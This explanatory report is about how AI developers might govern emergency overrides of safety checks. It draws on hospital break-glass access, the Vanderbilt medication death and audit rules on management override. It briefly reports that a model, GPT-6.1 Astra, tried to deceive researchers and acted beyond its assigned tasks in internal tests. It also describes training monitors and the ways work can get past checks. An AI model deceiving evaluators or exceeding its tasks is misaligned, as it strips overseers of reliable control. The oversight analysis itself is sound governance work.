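# Governing emergency overrides of safety checks at AI developers

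## What an emergency override is, and which checks it bypasses

An emergency override is a deliberate decision to go ahead even though a safety check has failed or nobody has run it. A safety check is any step meant to stop or delay an unsafe action. Developers of large AI models rely on many of these checks, from tests for dangerous abilities to the sign-off before a release. Staff sometimes need to bypass one quickly, a problem hospitals have had for much longer.

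Suppose an ambulance brings an unconscious woman to an emergency department. Her record lists her medications and allergies, but the hospital has locked it because she works there and curious colleagues might look. The doctor on duty has never treated her and has no permission to open it. The doctor re-enters their password, types "unconscious, need medication history", and the record opens. A few days later, someone in the compliance office finds the entry and checks whether the reason was valid. A doctor who had used the override to look up a neighbour would have to justify it.

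An emergency override is usually called break-glass access, after the pane over a fire alarm. A user can get access immediately, without normal permission, on condition that the system records it and somebody reviews it. *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, a guide from the American Medical Association, describes the ordinary form, which requires extra authentication, a specific written reason, and designated security or compliance staff who track each access. *Extraordinary User Access (Break the Glass) Security Audit Trigger*, a draft from the health data standards body HL7, requires a record system to log every successful use, with the date and time, the network address, the user's identity where known, and the rationale. Australia's national health record has a similar emergency function.

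Organisations normally split a sensitive task so that no one person can request it, approve it, carry it out and review it. Banks depend on this separation of duties, so the clerk who enters a large payment cannot also release it. Break-glass access suspends most of the separation. The doctor requests, approves and acts within about ten seconds, leaving only a post-hoc audit, which is a review after the event by someone who took no part in it. If nobody reads the log, everyone at the hospital has access after one extra click, with no check by anyone else.

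### What US law requires of hospitals

The American rules for electronic health records come from the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* requires hospitals to give every user a unique identity, to have "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency", and to have audit controls, which record and examine activity in the systems holding the data. A neighbouring provision in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also requires hospitals to review their audit logs and access reports regularly and to have a policy of sanctions for staff who break the rules.

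The law requires emergency access, a log and a review, but hospitals and vendors have had to fill in the rest. The emergency provision does not define an emergency (its wording would cover a power failure as well as an unconscious patient), specify who may invoke the procedure, or require the user to give a reason. The review must happen "regularly", but there is no deadline. As the AMA points out, the separate HIPAA Privacy Rule does not specifically require break-glass functions for the records of hospital staff either. A hospital that wants the feature asks its software vendor to switch it on.

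The Security Rule did not change in 2025 or 2026, and its technical safeguards were last amended in January 2013. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed an overhaul that would add a yearly compliance audit and make every listed measure mandatory, including those that now leave a hospital some discretion. The emergency access procedure and the activity review are already mandatory. Higgins and Hafkey report in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) that the target date for final action slipped from May 2026 to July 2027. In November 2026 the EHR Association, a trade group of record-software makers, still considered either a final rule or a new proposal possible, in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026). The department revised a separate HIPAA rule, the Privacy Rule, that same month. The new version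 takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from GAO, Congress's audit office.

### The checks in an AI developer's pipeline

At an AI developer, different people run a series of safety checks over a period of months. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about their checks to establish the order in which they happen. That order is based on the companies' own descriptions, and other developers may arrange their checks differently.

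The first check is monitoring during the training run. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's current version. Automated detectors monitor the model's internal activity and refer anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which look for problems such as unauthorised access and data theft. If a breach of a critical security boundary seems likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by reward) and for evaluations wherever a model at or above the level of its Sol model uses tools. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers, which gives a team in a hurry an obvious reason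 to cut it.

Training can also have a gate, a point that work may not pass until it meets a stated condition or a named person approves. In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller experiments gave more evidence that the model would behave as intended. A month later, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier. It called the full version aspirational, so this gate is still partly a plan.

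The next checks are capability and safety evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses test scores as proxies for risk, such as the risk that a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. If a score is above a preset level, the model may have reached a higher risk tier, and OpenAI then weighs further evidence, such as red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits as ways to assess alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developer intends. The developer's own staff run most of these evaluations, and outsiders take part by invitation. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 cites tests by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, on how far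 the model could automate AI research.

Safeguards testing is separate from the evaluations, which measure the model itself. It tests the protections around the model, mostly filters that block dangerous requests. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the filters. Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. Under OpenAI's framework, outside experts "may" stress-test the safeguards of a model that is nearing a new risk tier, so the company decides whether they do.

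The check most people think of is the decision to release a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Leadership can therefore release a model against safety advice without breaking any rule. The company also records why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and what would undermine that judgement, so a later reviewer can check the decision against that record.

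Deployment proceeds in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* puts internal use, with alignment tests and close monitoring, between the research sandbox and public release. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone. Mythos is for organisations that apply through a verification programme, where the check is the vetting of the applicant.

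After releasing a model, its developer continues to rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation), adjust the filters and ship updated versions. OpenAI's governance framework provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations at this stage, which the company may run from time to time when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that the risk has materially changed. An edited prompt would qualify only for the second reason, and the framework does not name a team responsible for noticing such a change in risk. In ordinary software practice, a colleague reviews such an edit before it goes live. That review looks like the weakest of the checks, given that one changed line can reach every user within minutes.

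| Step | Who normally runs the check | What an override would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Safety, security and research teams | The run continues although nobody has cleared the alarm |
| Capability and safety evaluations | Developer's staff, some invited outsiders | The model moves on with tests unfinished |
| Safeguards testing | Internal and external red-teamers | A new filter goes live before anyone has attacked it |
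| Release decision | Advisory group, leadership, board committee | Leadership releases against the group's advice |
| Staged deployment | Staff who vet customers and monitor use | A customer gets access before the vetting is complete |
| Later changes to prompts and settings | Engineers and their reviewers | An edit goes live without review |

### Five ways past a check

Every entry in the last column describes an authorised override, in which someone with the authority to skip a check decides to do so in one particular case. For example, the head of safety lets a patch go out on Friday night while half the evaluations are still running. She knows which check she is skipping and why, and her colleagues can ask her about it on Monday. Work can also get past a check in four other ways that are harder to see.

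A standing exemption lets a whole class of work skip the check. Anthropic's Mythos programme is close to this, because an organisation that passes vetting gets looser safeguards from then on. OpenAI, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes running its models with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity tests, so that the tests would show the models' full abilities. There are good reasons for both, but somebody weighed the risk once, in general, and nobody judges the individual uses that follow.

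A developer can also limit a safety check without skipping it entirely. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that some outside testers now get far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Often they share a single connection to the model with other testers, with a usage limit that prevents them from finishing large tests in the time they have. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed these limits to developers granting access voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side." Axios does not name the testers or developers concerned, and "some" could mean a handful. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot OpenAI has since begun, which embeds assessors from four outside organisations in the company and may ease the problem there.

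In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its safety staff and outside groups "just days" to test its latest models, while GPT-4's testers had up to six months. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* summarises the story. OpenAI answered that it had automated some of the tests, which is a fair point because a faster test isn't necessarily a worse one. But by the same account, GPT-4's testers found dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. Automation speeds up tests that somebody has already thought of, and it is less clear that it would have found those capabilities. A developer can truthfully write "evaluated by external testers" however long the testers had.

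The fourth way is to change the rule, for example by moving a threshold that a model has failed. Under OpenAI's governance framework, the legal department oversees amendments, material ones go before a board committee, and the company publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. This leaves a record, but only of the change to the general rule. Once the new rule is in force, a release that would have needed an override under the old rule can go ahead without one.

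The last is circumvention, which means getting past a check without authority. In May 2025, for example, someone at xAI changed the instructions of the company's chatbot Grok without the required review.

After an authorised override, an auditor can find a named person, a time, a check, a reason and a particular piece of work, and can ask whether the reason was good enough. A standing exemption involves no decision about the individual case, a shortened check is recorded as a pass, and work done after a rule change complies with the new rule. Circumvention may leave traces in a log that let the auditor investigate the breach, but there is no judgement to assess because nobody with authority made one.

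A low override rate (the share of all passages through a check that happened by override) is therefore weak evidence of good discipline. A developer could reduce it to zero by exempting whatever used to need an override, or by cutting the test down to fit the schedule. Making overrides slow or embarrassing will probably shift some cases to the other four routes.

### Why some checks need a way past them

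Banning overrides would be simpler, but developers need them because waiting for a check to finish can be unsafe. Waiting is mostly safe before a release, when another week of testing costs the developer revenue and delays customers, but it can be dangerous afterward. Suppose users discover a prompt that gets a public model past its biology filter. Engineers have a corrected filter within two hours, but the full safeguards tests take four days. If the check is a hard block, meaning one that engineers cannot bypass, the developer leaves a known hole open for four days while it tests the new filter for others. It could switch the model off in the meantime, and sometimes it should, but by then other people may depend on the model for urgent work.

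Strict checks also have everyday drawbacks. The AMA, which speaks for doctors, argues that hospitals that put break-glass locks on all their employees' records take clinicians' time away from patients, though it gives no measurements. It suggests locking only the records of employees who ask for it. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for the filters on Fable 5.1 and accepts that they will go on blocking some harmless requests. A soft warning, which the user can dismiss, avoids most of these drawbacks but gives correspondingly less protection. Staff who face an urgent problem and have no permitted way past a hard block may well get around it anyway, perhaps with a borrowed password, and the log will then show the wrong name and no reason.

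## Deciding which checks may be bypassed and what counts as an emergency

A developer should decide which checks its staff may bypass before an emergency arises, because it is hard to judge this well during one. It can give no one the power to bypass certain checks, let staff override others on grounds written down in advance, and leave minor ones to the judgement of whoever is doing the work.

Four criteria help decide which checks may be bypassed: how severe the harm would be if a fault got through, whether anyone could undo it, how fast it would arrive, and what harm waiting would do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses something close to the first three to choose which dangers to track and test for. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable".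 These criteria would work equally well for deciding which tests nobody may skip.

The table applies all four to some checks at an AI developer. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

| Check | Harm if a fault gets through | Cost of waiting | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related tests before publishing a model's weights | Possibly mass deaths, and nobody can recall the copies | Later benefits, lost revenue | Nobody may bypass it |
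| Full safeguards tests on a corrected filter | Possibly serious, but engineers can restore the old filter | A known hole stays open | Override on stated grounds |
| A colleague's review of a system prompt edit | Reaches every user within minutes, but easy to reverse | Usually small, large if the current prompt is doing harm | Override on stated grounds |
| Repeating a passed test after a cosmetic change | Small | Small | Engineer's discretion |

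Hospitals sort drugs in much the same way, and a death in 2017 exposed what can go wrong when they do it badly.

### The medication cabinet at Vanderbilt

Many hospital wards keep their drugs in an automated dispensing cabinet, a computerised cupboard with locked drawers. Normally a doctor orders a drug and a pharmacist reviews the order for problems such as a wrong dose or an allergy. The drug then appears under the patient's name on the cabinet's screen, and the nurse selects it to unlock a drawer. In an emergency the nurse can press override to get access to a much larger selection of drugs before a pharmacist has reviewed the order.

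On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, aged 75, was recovering from a brain bleed at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her before a scan, so her doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse who was helping out across the unit and training a new colleague, typed "VE" into the medication cabinet.

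*Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, by the American nonprofit Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), uses the federal inspectors' report to reconstruct what happened next. The cabinet searched by generic name unless the user changed the setting, so Versed did not come up. Vaught switched to override, typed "VE" again and took the first result, which was vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. A red box on the screen warned that the drug should go with an order for immediate treatment. Vaught read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but not the name on the front. She injected Murphey and left for another job. About 25 to 30 minutes later, a porter found Murphey unresponsive and without a pulse. Doctors restarted her heart, but her brain was badly damaged, and she died the next day after they withdrew life support.

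The override did not save time. The inspectors' timeline shows that a pharmacist approved the sedative at 2:49 p.m., ten minutes before Vaught took out the vecuronium, so the right drug was already available under Murphey's name. There was also no emergency, since a late sedative would only have meant rescheduling a scan.

Hospital policy reasonably allowed staff to skip the pharmacist's review when a delay would harm the patient, but the cabinet did not enforce this rule. Vanderbilt listed vecuronium as a high-alert drug, one of those most likely to cause serious harm if used in error, yet it had no special precautions for removing such drugs by override. The inspectors also found that the hospital had not reported the death to the state or thoroughly analysed its causes. They concluded that the hospital's failings put patients in "immediate jeopardy", which briefly threatened its payments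 from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. The hospital submitted a list of corrections, the *Vanderbilt Corrective Plan*, but stated that it was not admitting the findings were true.

Vanderbilt took vecuronium off the override list but kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, because doctors need such a drug immediately when they put a breathing tube into a patient who is suffocating. The inspectors pressed the hospital on what would prevent the same error with rocuronium. Managers answered that delays could hurt patients and that the remaining risk was worth taking. Their reason is good, but it applies only to patients who need a breathing tube. ISMP recommends that staff justify each override by the situation, not merely by the drug's presence on a list. Similarly, an AI developer's rule that "safeguards tests may be overridden" is too loose unless it states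 the circumstances.

### Routine overrides and the question of blame

Vaught told the state nursing board that overriding was "something we did as part of our practice every day", and that nurses could not get a bag of fluids without it. She testified that a software upgrade in 2017 was causing delays at the cabinets, and that Vanderbilt had told nurses to use overrides to get round them. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* also reports that a former Vanderbilt nurse, testifying for the prosecution, said all the hospital's nurses were facing such delays in late 2017 and could use overrides to overcome them. The hospital's medication safety officer testified that the hospital had fixed the technical problems weeks before Murphey's death. Both accounts could be true, since staff who have spent weeks using overrides to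 get around slow software may well keep using them after the software improves, at which point the emergency override is close to a standing exemption.

In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, but acquitted her of the more serious charge of reckless homicide. KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022) reports that the prosecutor compared her to a drunken driver and her lawyer called her a scapegoat for the hospital's faulty systems. She had already told the nursing board that she had become "complacent" and "distracted". WHYY's *Tennessee nurse convicted in lethal drug error sentenced to 3 years probation* reports that the judge gave her three years' probation, after which the court would expunge the conviction.

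Vanderbilt received no punishment. A state investigator testified that the state health department believed the hospital bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", but one of the department's lawyers had advised that it could discipline a hospital only for gross negligence. The hospital had told the medical examiner that Murphey died of natural causes, and its settlement with her family barred them from discussing the death. An anonymous tip revealed the error.

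The American Nurses Association called the verdict a "dangerous precedent" that would discourage nurses from reporting mistakes. *Avoiding the Blame Game in Preventing Medical Errors*, from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, also predicts that prosecutions will lead people to hide errors, and adds that the person nearest the patient is rarely solely responsible. Neither organisation offers data showing a drop in reporting, but the prediction is plausible, and a developer that learns of its overrides mainly from the people who made them should take it seriously.

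Vaught was responsible for reading the label, and no flaw in the cabinet stopped her. But prosecutors also treated the override as reckless, and that part of the case is much weaker if her account of the hospital's instructions is right. An employer that tells staff to use an emergency override for everyday work can't fairly treat its use as misconduct once something goes wrong.

### How hospitals now limit overrides

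ISMP recommends that hospitals limit overrides to defined emergencies and a small set of drugs. Its examples are antidotes, drugs that reverse the effects of other drugs, life-saving medication, and relief for acute pain or uncontrollable vomiting. It would keep many high-alert drugs off the override list. For certain drugs removed by override, it recommends that a second practitioner check the patient, drug, strength and purpose at the cabinet.

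ISMP also asks for a doctor's order, which can be spoken, before a nurse removes any drug, even by override. The override then bypasses only the pharmacist. AI developers could make their overrides similarly narrow, so that an engineer who gets permission to skip a slow evaluation still needs a colleague to review the code.

As an extra restriction on paralysing drugs, ISMP advises removing them from any area that does not routinely need them, according to ECRI's *Three New Best Practices in the 2024-2025 Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices*. An override cannot release a drug that isn't in the cabinet. The 2026 edition of ISMP's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals*, a guide to problems that continue to kill and injure patients despite repeated warnings, still covers both cabinet overrides and accidental paralysis. Two large cabinet makers have added a search that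 requires five letters of a drug's name, which would have separated Versed from vecuronium, but hospitals must opt in, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ISMP urges enhanced safety measures for dispensing cabinets*.

Measured override rates are lower than "every day" suggests, but practice can be poor even when the rate is low. *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets* (Said, Joosub and colleagues, 2024) examined three months of overrides at a Saudi hospital. The override rate was 1.9%, well below the hospital's limit of 5%, but only three of the 664 overrides met every standard for a proper override. About a third had no doctor's order, nearly another third had only a spoken order that nobody had written down, and 11% were for orders that were not urgent. The researchers recommend a limit well below 5%. A lower limit would probably do little by itself,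 because the hospital was already far below the existing one and almost none of its overrides met the standards.

*Automated dispensing cabinet overrides* (Paterson, Manning and Schmidt, 2022) found that overrides in a children's emergency department, where emergencies are common, were frequently avoidable and not for emergencies.

A trial in the intensive care unit of a US veterans' hospital compared three remedies over 60 weeks. *Implementation of Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) Initiatives* reports that teaching nurses one to one produced a large and lasting fall in overrides. A list of permitted override drugs had no statistically significant effect, and restricting nurses' access to the drug cabinet had one only on overrides of fentanyl infusions, the item they overrode most. The monthly override rate for all drugs fell from 7.63% to 2.90% after November 2019. The trial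 suggests that staff need to understand a list before it changes what they do. It doesn't prove that lists are useless, because it covered one unit with no comparison group, and the list may have arrived after the teaching had already removed the easy cases.

A related shortcut lets staff take drugs from a cabinet under generic information instead of a particular patient's name. VA OIG's *Pharmacy Automated Dispensing Cabinets Need Improved Monitoring for Accountability over High-Risk Medications* (2025), a report by the inspector general for US veterans' services, covers high-risk drugs that are not controlled substances, such as the anaesthetic propofol. It estimates that veterans' hospitals could not fully account for 46% of some 23,500 removals made this way from one type of cabinet in a year. Even when an emergency justifies skipping a review, it seldom justifies failing to record which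 patient the drug was for.

### Comparing the harm of waiting with the harm of skipping

Someone who wants to override a check needs a way to tell whether the case is urgent enough. A simple test is to bypass the check only if

h × t > p × H

where h is the harm done by each hour of waiting, t is the number of hours the override would save, p is the chance that the check would have caught a serious fault, and H is the harm that fault would do.

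Suppose a flaw in a public AI model lets criminals break into two customer accounts an hour. Engineers have a fix, and skipping one of its tests would get it out 48 hours sooner. The test looks for a fault that would expose 5,000 accounts. If the engineers run the test, criminals will break into 2 × 48 = 96 more accounts in the meantime. If there is a 1% chance that the test would catch such a fault, skipping it would expose 50 accounts on average, so the engineers should skip it. If the chance is 3%, skipping it would expose 150 on average, so they should wait. The expected losses are equal when the chance is 96 ÷ 5,000, or 1.92%, so the engineers should skip the test only if the chance is lower than that.

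The developer should count only the harm of waiting that would remain after trying the alternatives. If switching off one feature cuts the break-ins to one every two hours, only 24 accounts would be broken into during the wait, and the engineers should run the test even at 1%. The developer must also count only the hours that the override would save. At Vanderbilt the override saved no time, so no estimate of the risk could have justified it.

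Being able to reverse a release lowers H. If the engineers release the fix, finish the test afterwards and can withdraw the fix if it fails the test, a fault might expose 1,000 accounts instead of 5,000. Even with a 3% chance of a fault, the expected number of exposed accounts is then 30, so they should go ahead.

The formula also shows why some checks should have no override at all. Raising H to five million lowers the break-even chance to about 1 in 52,000. Nobody can tell whether the real chance is above or below that, especially in the middle of the night, so nobody can honestly calculate that skipping the test is justified. Only an enormous harm from waiting could justify it, and a developer facing such a harm should usually withdraw the model instead of rushing out a new version.

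The test adds up harms as though they were all of one kind, and its result is only as good as the guesses that go into it. It also doesn't specify whose harm counts. A developer that counts its own lost sales in h can justify almost any override, so h should include only harm to people outside the company.

### Why people under pressure underestimate the risk

Wishful thinking is most likely to distort the estimate of p. Complaints about the current problem arrive every hour, while the fault the check might find is hypothetical. The person estimating p may also have written the fix, and so probably believes it works.

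Experience misleads people too, because most checks pass. An engineer who has watched a test pass sixty times in a row will feel sure it will pass again. But if 3% of changes contained a serious fault, sixty clean passes in a row would still happen about 16% of the time. To be 95% confident that the chance of a serious fault is below the break-even point of 1.92%, she would need about 155 clean passes in a row. Most of those would still come from changes made at normal speed, and a fix written in two hours is more likely to contain a mistake.

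The hospital evidence supports the same conclusion, though it concerns habits rather than estimates. *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe*, from the operating-room nurses' association AORN, relays ISMP's finding that practitioners too often see the override as "a routine step, rather than a risky one". In the Saudi study, 5.3% of overrides involved errors that nobody recognised at the time. Most may have been harmless, but staff who don't notice their errors will keep believing errors are rare.

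A developer can reduce the problem by setting a default value of p for each check in advance, based on how often that check has found serious faults. Anyone who wants to use a lower value during an emergency should have to provide evidence for it. The default should be higher for a hurried fix, but the developer can only guess how much higher until it has its own records.

### Overrides that add protection

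Some overrides make users safer immediately. An engineer may want to withdraw a model that is helping attackers, or roll it back to last week's version, without the usual approvals and notice to customers. Such overrides should need less approval than those that remove protection.

Withdrawing a model needlessly usually does limited harm, because staff can restore it within hours, whereas each hour of waiting for a signature may do a lot. ISMP's list of drugs suitable for override follows the same logic by including antidotes and reversal drugs. Vanderbilt's arrangements in 2018 were closer to the opposite. A nurse in intensive care could get rocuronium from the cabinet by override, but had to go through the anaesthesia department for the drug that reverses it. The step that undoes a harm should not be harder than the one that causes it, although faster access to the reversal drug would probably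 not have saved Murphey, as nobody noticed her condition for half an hour.

Withdrawing a model can hurt people who depend on it, such as patients at a hospital that uses it to sort urgent cases. Restoring an older version may bring back a flaw that engineers have since fixed. Staff can also present almost any change as protective. For example, someone might switch off a monitor because it is leaking private data, which removes one risk but creates another.

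These objections justify some limits on withdrawing or restoring a model in an emergency, but they don't justify requiring the full set of approvals. One person on duty should be able to withdraw a model, or restore an earlier version that passed its checks and has no known serious vulnerability, and explain afterwards. Putting the newer version back should require the normal checks. A change that removes any safeguard should count as removing protection, whatever else it does. If losing a service could endanger people, the developer should agree on a fallback with its customers beforehand, because the person on duty can't arrange one in ten minutes.

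OpenAI already leans this way in monitoring training runs, because it expects staff to pause a run when they can't clear a serious alarm within 30 minutes. Its Preparedness Framework is less clear about rollbacks. It calls for several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure and for procedures to restore earlier versions, but it does not set a lighter approval requirement for restoring them.

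### Whether a launch date is ever an emergency

The same OpenAI framework has a fast-track clause. In the "rare case that a risk of severe harm rapidly develops", staff can ask the Safety Advisory Group to process a report urgently, and the group's chair should coordinate with the company's leadership on any immediate reaction. The framework's example is a change in OpenAI's understanding of a model's safety. The clause speeds up the review but doesn't cancel it, and a launch deadline is not grounds for using it.

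That is a sound distinction, but it doesn't stop a rushed launch. The framework separately lets OpenAI's leadership decide without the advisory group's participation, so executives in a hurry have no need of the fast track. (Another clause, on relaxing safeguards after a rival releases a risky model, concerns a change of rule and not an emergency.)

A launch date on its own is almost never an emergency. The developer chose it, knew about it for weeks or months, and could have started the tests earlier or moved the date. Missing it mainly hurts the company, through lost money and embarrassment. Delay also harms the public when a model would help doctors or scientists, but that benefit is spread over years and many users, and it is hard to show that a particular 48 hours matters. The benefit also depends on the model being safe enough to use, which the check is meant to determine.

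The exception is a release that would stop a harm already under way. If attackers are exploiting a software flaw and a new model can find and repair it, delay causes measurable harm. Even then, the emergency is the attack, so the override should allow only the access needed to respond to it, perhaps for the few teams making repairs, and the public launch can wait until the full tests are complete.

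In September 2026, a safety check stopped a planned launch. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October as intended, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. In internal tests, however, it tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal.

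This is good evidence that OpenAI's checks can stop a valuable product, but weaker evidence about how they would hold under heavier pressure. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so it already had new products to sell. The public also doesn't know how far below the bar the model fell, or whether anyone asked for an override and, if so, who refused it.

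Researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision to halt GPT-6.1 Astra. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the decision great news but argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. OpenAI's leadership had the authority to release the model anyway, and under the company's framework only its board could have reversed that release decision.

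## Choosing who may authorise an override

An override involves four roles. A requester argues for it, an approver decides whether to allow it, an operator carries it out, and a reviewer examines it afterwards. A doctor who uses emergency access to open a restricted patient record fills the first three roles alone.

Separation of duties usually requires three people for an override. The engineer who asks for it can usually also carry it out, but the approver should be someone who did not write the fix, and the reviewer should be a third person. A separate operator is worth adding when the step is irreversible, because that person can refuse to go beyond what the approver allowed. OpenAI lists multi-party approval among its controls on unreleased model weights, which nobody can recall once they leak.

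The approver must also be free to refuse. A junior engineer's approval adds very little protection when the request comes from their own manager. Similarly, if an engineer's AI agent drafts a change and a second agent working for the same engineer approves it, one person has still made the decision.

### Matching the approver to the urgency and the stakes

People can authorise their own overrides in seconds, with review afterwards. Self-authorisation works tolerably in hospitals because a delay can kill a patient, and because a doctor who misuses it usually exposes one patient's record at a time. An engineer who edits a public model's instructions can affect every user at once, so at AI developers self-authorisation suits little beyond steps that add protection, such as withdrawing a model.

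Financial firms rely on a second person's approval, which takes minutes if someone is on call. This catches slips and makes fraud harder, since a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, but it fails when both people share the same misunderstanding. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them nearly $900 million. Three people had approved the payment, as the bank's procedure required. A federal court in New York found in 2021 that all three had believed ticking one box in the payment software would keep the loan principal inside the bank, when they needed to tick three boxes. An approver should therefore check the result as well as the form. For a prompt edit, that means running the new prompt on a test copy and reading the model's output.

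A committee can combine expertise in fields such as biology, computer security and law, which helps when the question is difficult and there is at least a day to answer it. But its members can use one another to avoid responsibility, so one of them should be accountable for the decision. The board of directors is even slower and knows less about the technical details, but it is the only body in the company that can overrule the chief executive.

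In the example of the flaw that lets criminals break into two accounts an hour, waiting 15 minutes for a second engineer would let them break into roughly half an account on average. Waiting a day for a committee would raise that to 48 accounts, and waiting a week for a board meeting would raise it to 336. Suppose one request in ten is a mistake, because the chance of a serious fault is really 3% and the engineers should run the test. Refusing that request saves 54 accounts on average (150 minus 96). A second engineer who spots eight out of ten such mistakes saves about four accounts per request, far more than the half lost by waiting. Even a committee that never made an error would save only about five accounts per request, far fewer than the 48 lost by waiting for it.

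The committee becomes the better choice when the stakes are higher. If the fault could expose 500,000 accounts, the mistakes that the second engineer missed would expose about 300 accounts per request on average, far more than the committee's delay would. The inputs are invented, but a developer can replace them with its own.

| Approver | Typical delay | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
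| The requester | Seconds | Steps that add protection | Nobody questions the decision beforehand |
| A second person on call | Minutes | Urgent, reversible steps that remove protection | Both may share one mistake |
| A committee | Hours to days | Serious risks that need several kinds of expertise | Slow, and members can avoid responsibility |
| The board | Days | Decisions by the chief executive, or harm nobody can undo | Depends on what managers tell it |

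The procedure also needs a rule for when the approver doesn't answer. The request should go to a named deputy, and if the deputy doesn't answer either, the check should stay in force. If silence counted as approval, a requester could get an override by asking when neither was available.

### When senior managers override their own controls

None of these arrangements deals properly with senior managers, who can often tell staff to ignore a control. At the American telephone company WorldCom, senior finance managers had staff record billions of dollars of running costs as investments, which made the company look profitable. Its internal auditors uncovered the scheme in 2002.

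Auditors call it management override when managers get round a company's controls. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, makes auditors look for it even when there are no signs of dishonesty. Its *Fraud Risk Resources* names management override among the fraud risks that auditors must consider in particular, and its standard on fraud, *AS 2401*, requires three kinds of test for it, because managers can get round controls that otherwise appear to work well, in ways that nobody can predict. An AI developer could adapt all three tests.

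The first test examines journal entries (the individual records that make up a company's accounts) and other adjustments. Auditors look for entries by people who don't normally make them, entries at the end of the reporting period with little explanation, and entries in rarely used accounts. PCAOB's *Audit Focus* adds that entries made outside the normal course of business may escape the usual controls. At an AI developer, the equivalents are changes to prompts, filter settings, test thresholds and recorded scores. An auditor would pick out changes that an executive made directly, changes made in the last days before a launch, and scores edited after the test had finished. Under AS 2401, auditors also ask accounting staff about improper or unusual activity. They should ask engineers the same question in private, because an order given by phone doesn't appear in the log.

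For the second test, auditors look for bias in managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, by comparing earlier estimates with what happened. An AI developer's executives also make estimates, such as how many attacks a filter will stop or how many users a fault could reach. One optimistic estimate is weak evidence of bias. But if errors were random and about equally likely to fall on either side, at least ten of twelve estimates would understate the harm only about 2% of the time. A manager can also change the measure, as JPMorgan's managers did with a risk limit in 2012.

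The third test is whether a large and unusual transaction has a genuine business purpose. At an AI developer, the auditor would look at releases in an odd form, such as a "preview" open to a million people, an "internal test" that includes customers, or a new model under an old model's name. If the only explanation for the arrangement is that it avoids a check, it was probably an unrecorded override.

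Auditors don't always do these tests well, and PCAOB staff still publish guidance on common deficiencies in journal entry testing. The tests also happen after the event, so they deter and detect but can't stop a release, and they depend on the auditor's independence. American law makes a committee of the board, not management, responsible for hiring a listed company's outside auditor. An AI developer could similarly have its reviewer, whether an employee or an outside assessor, report to the board's safety committee.

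### The unreviewed changes to Grok's instructions

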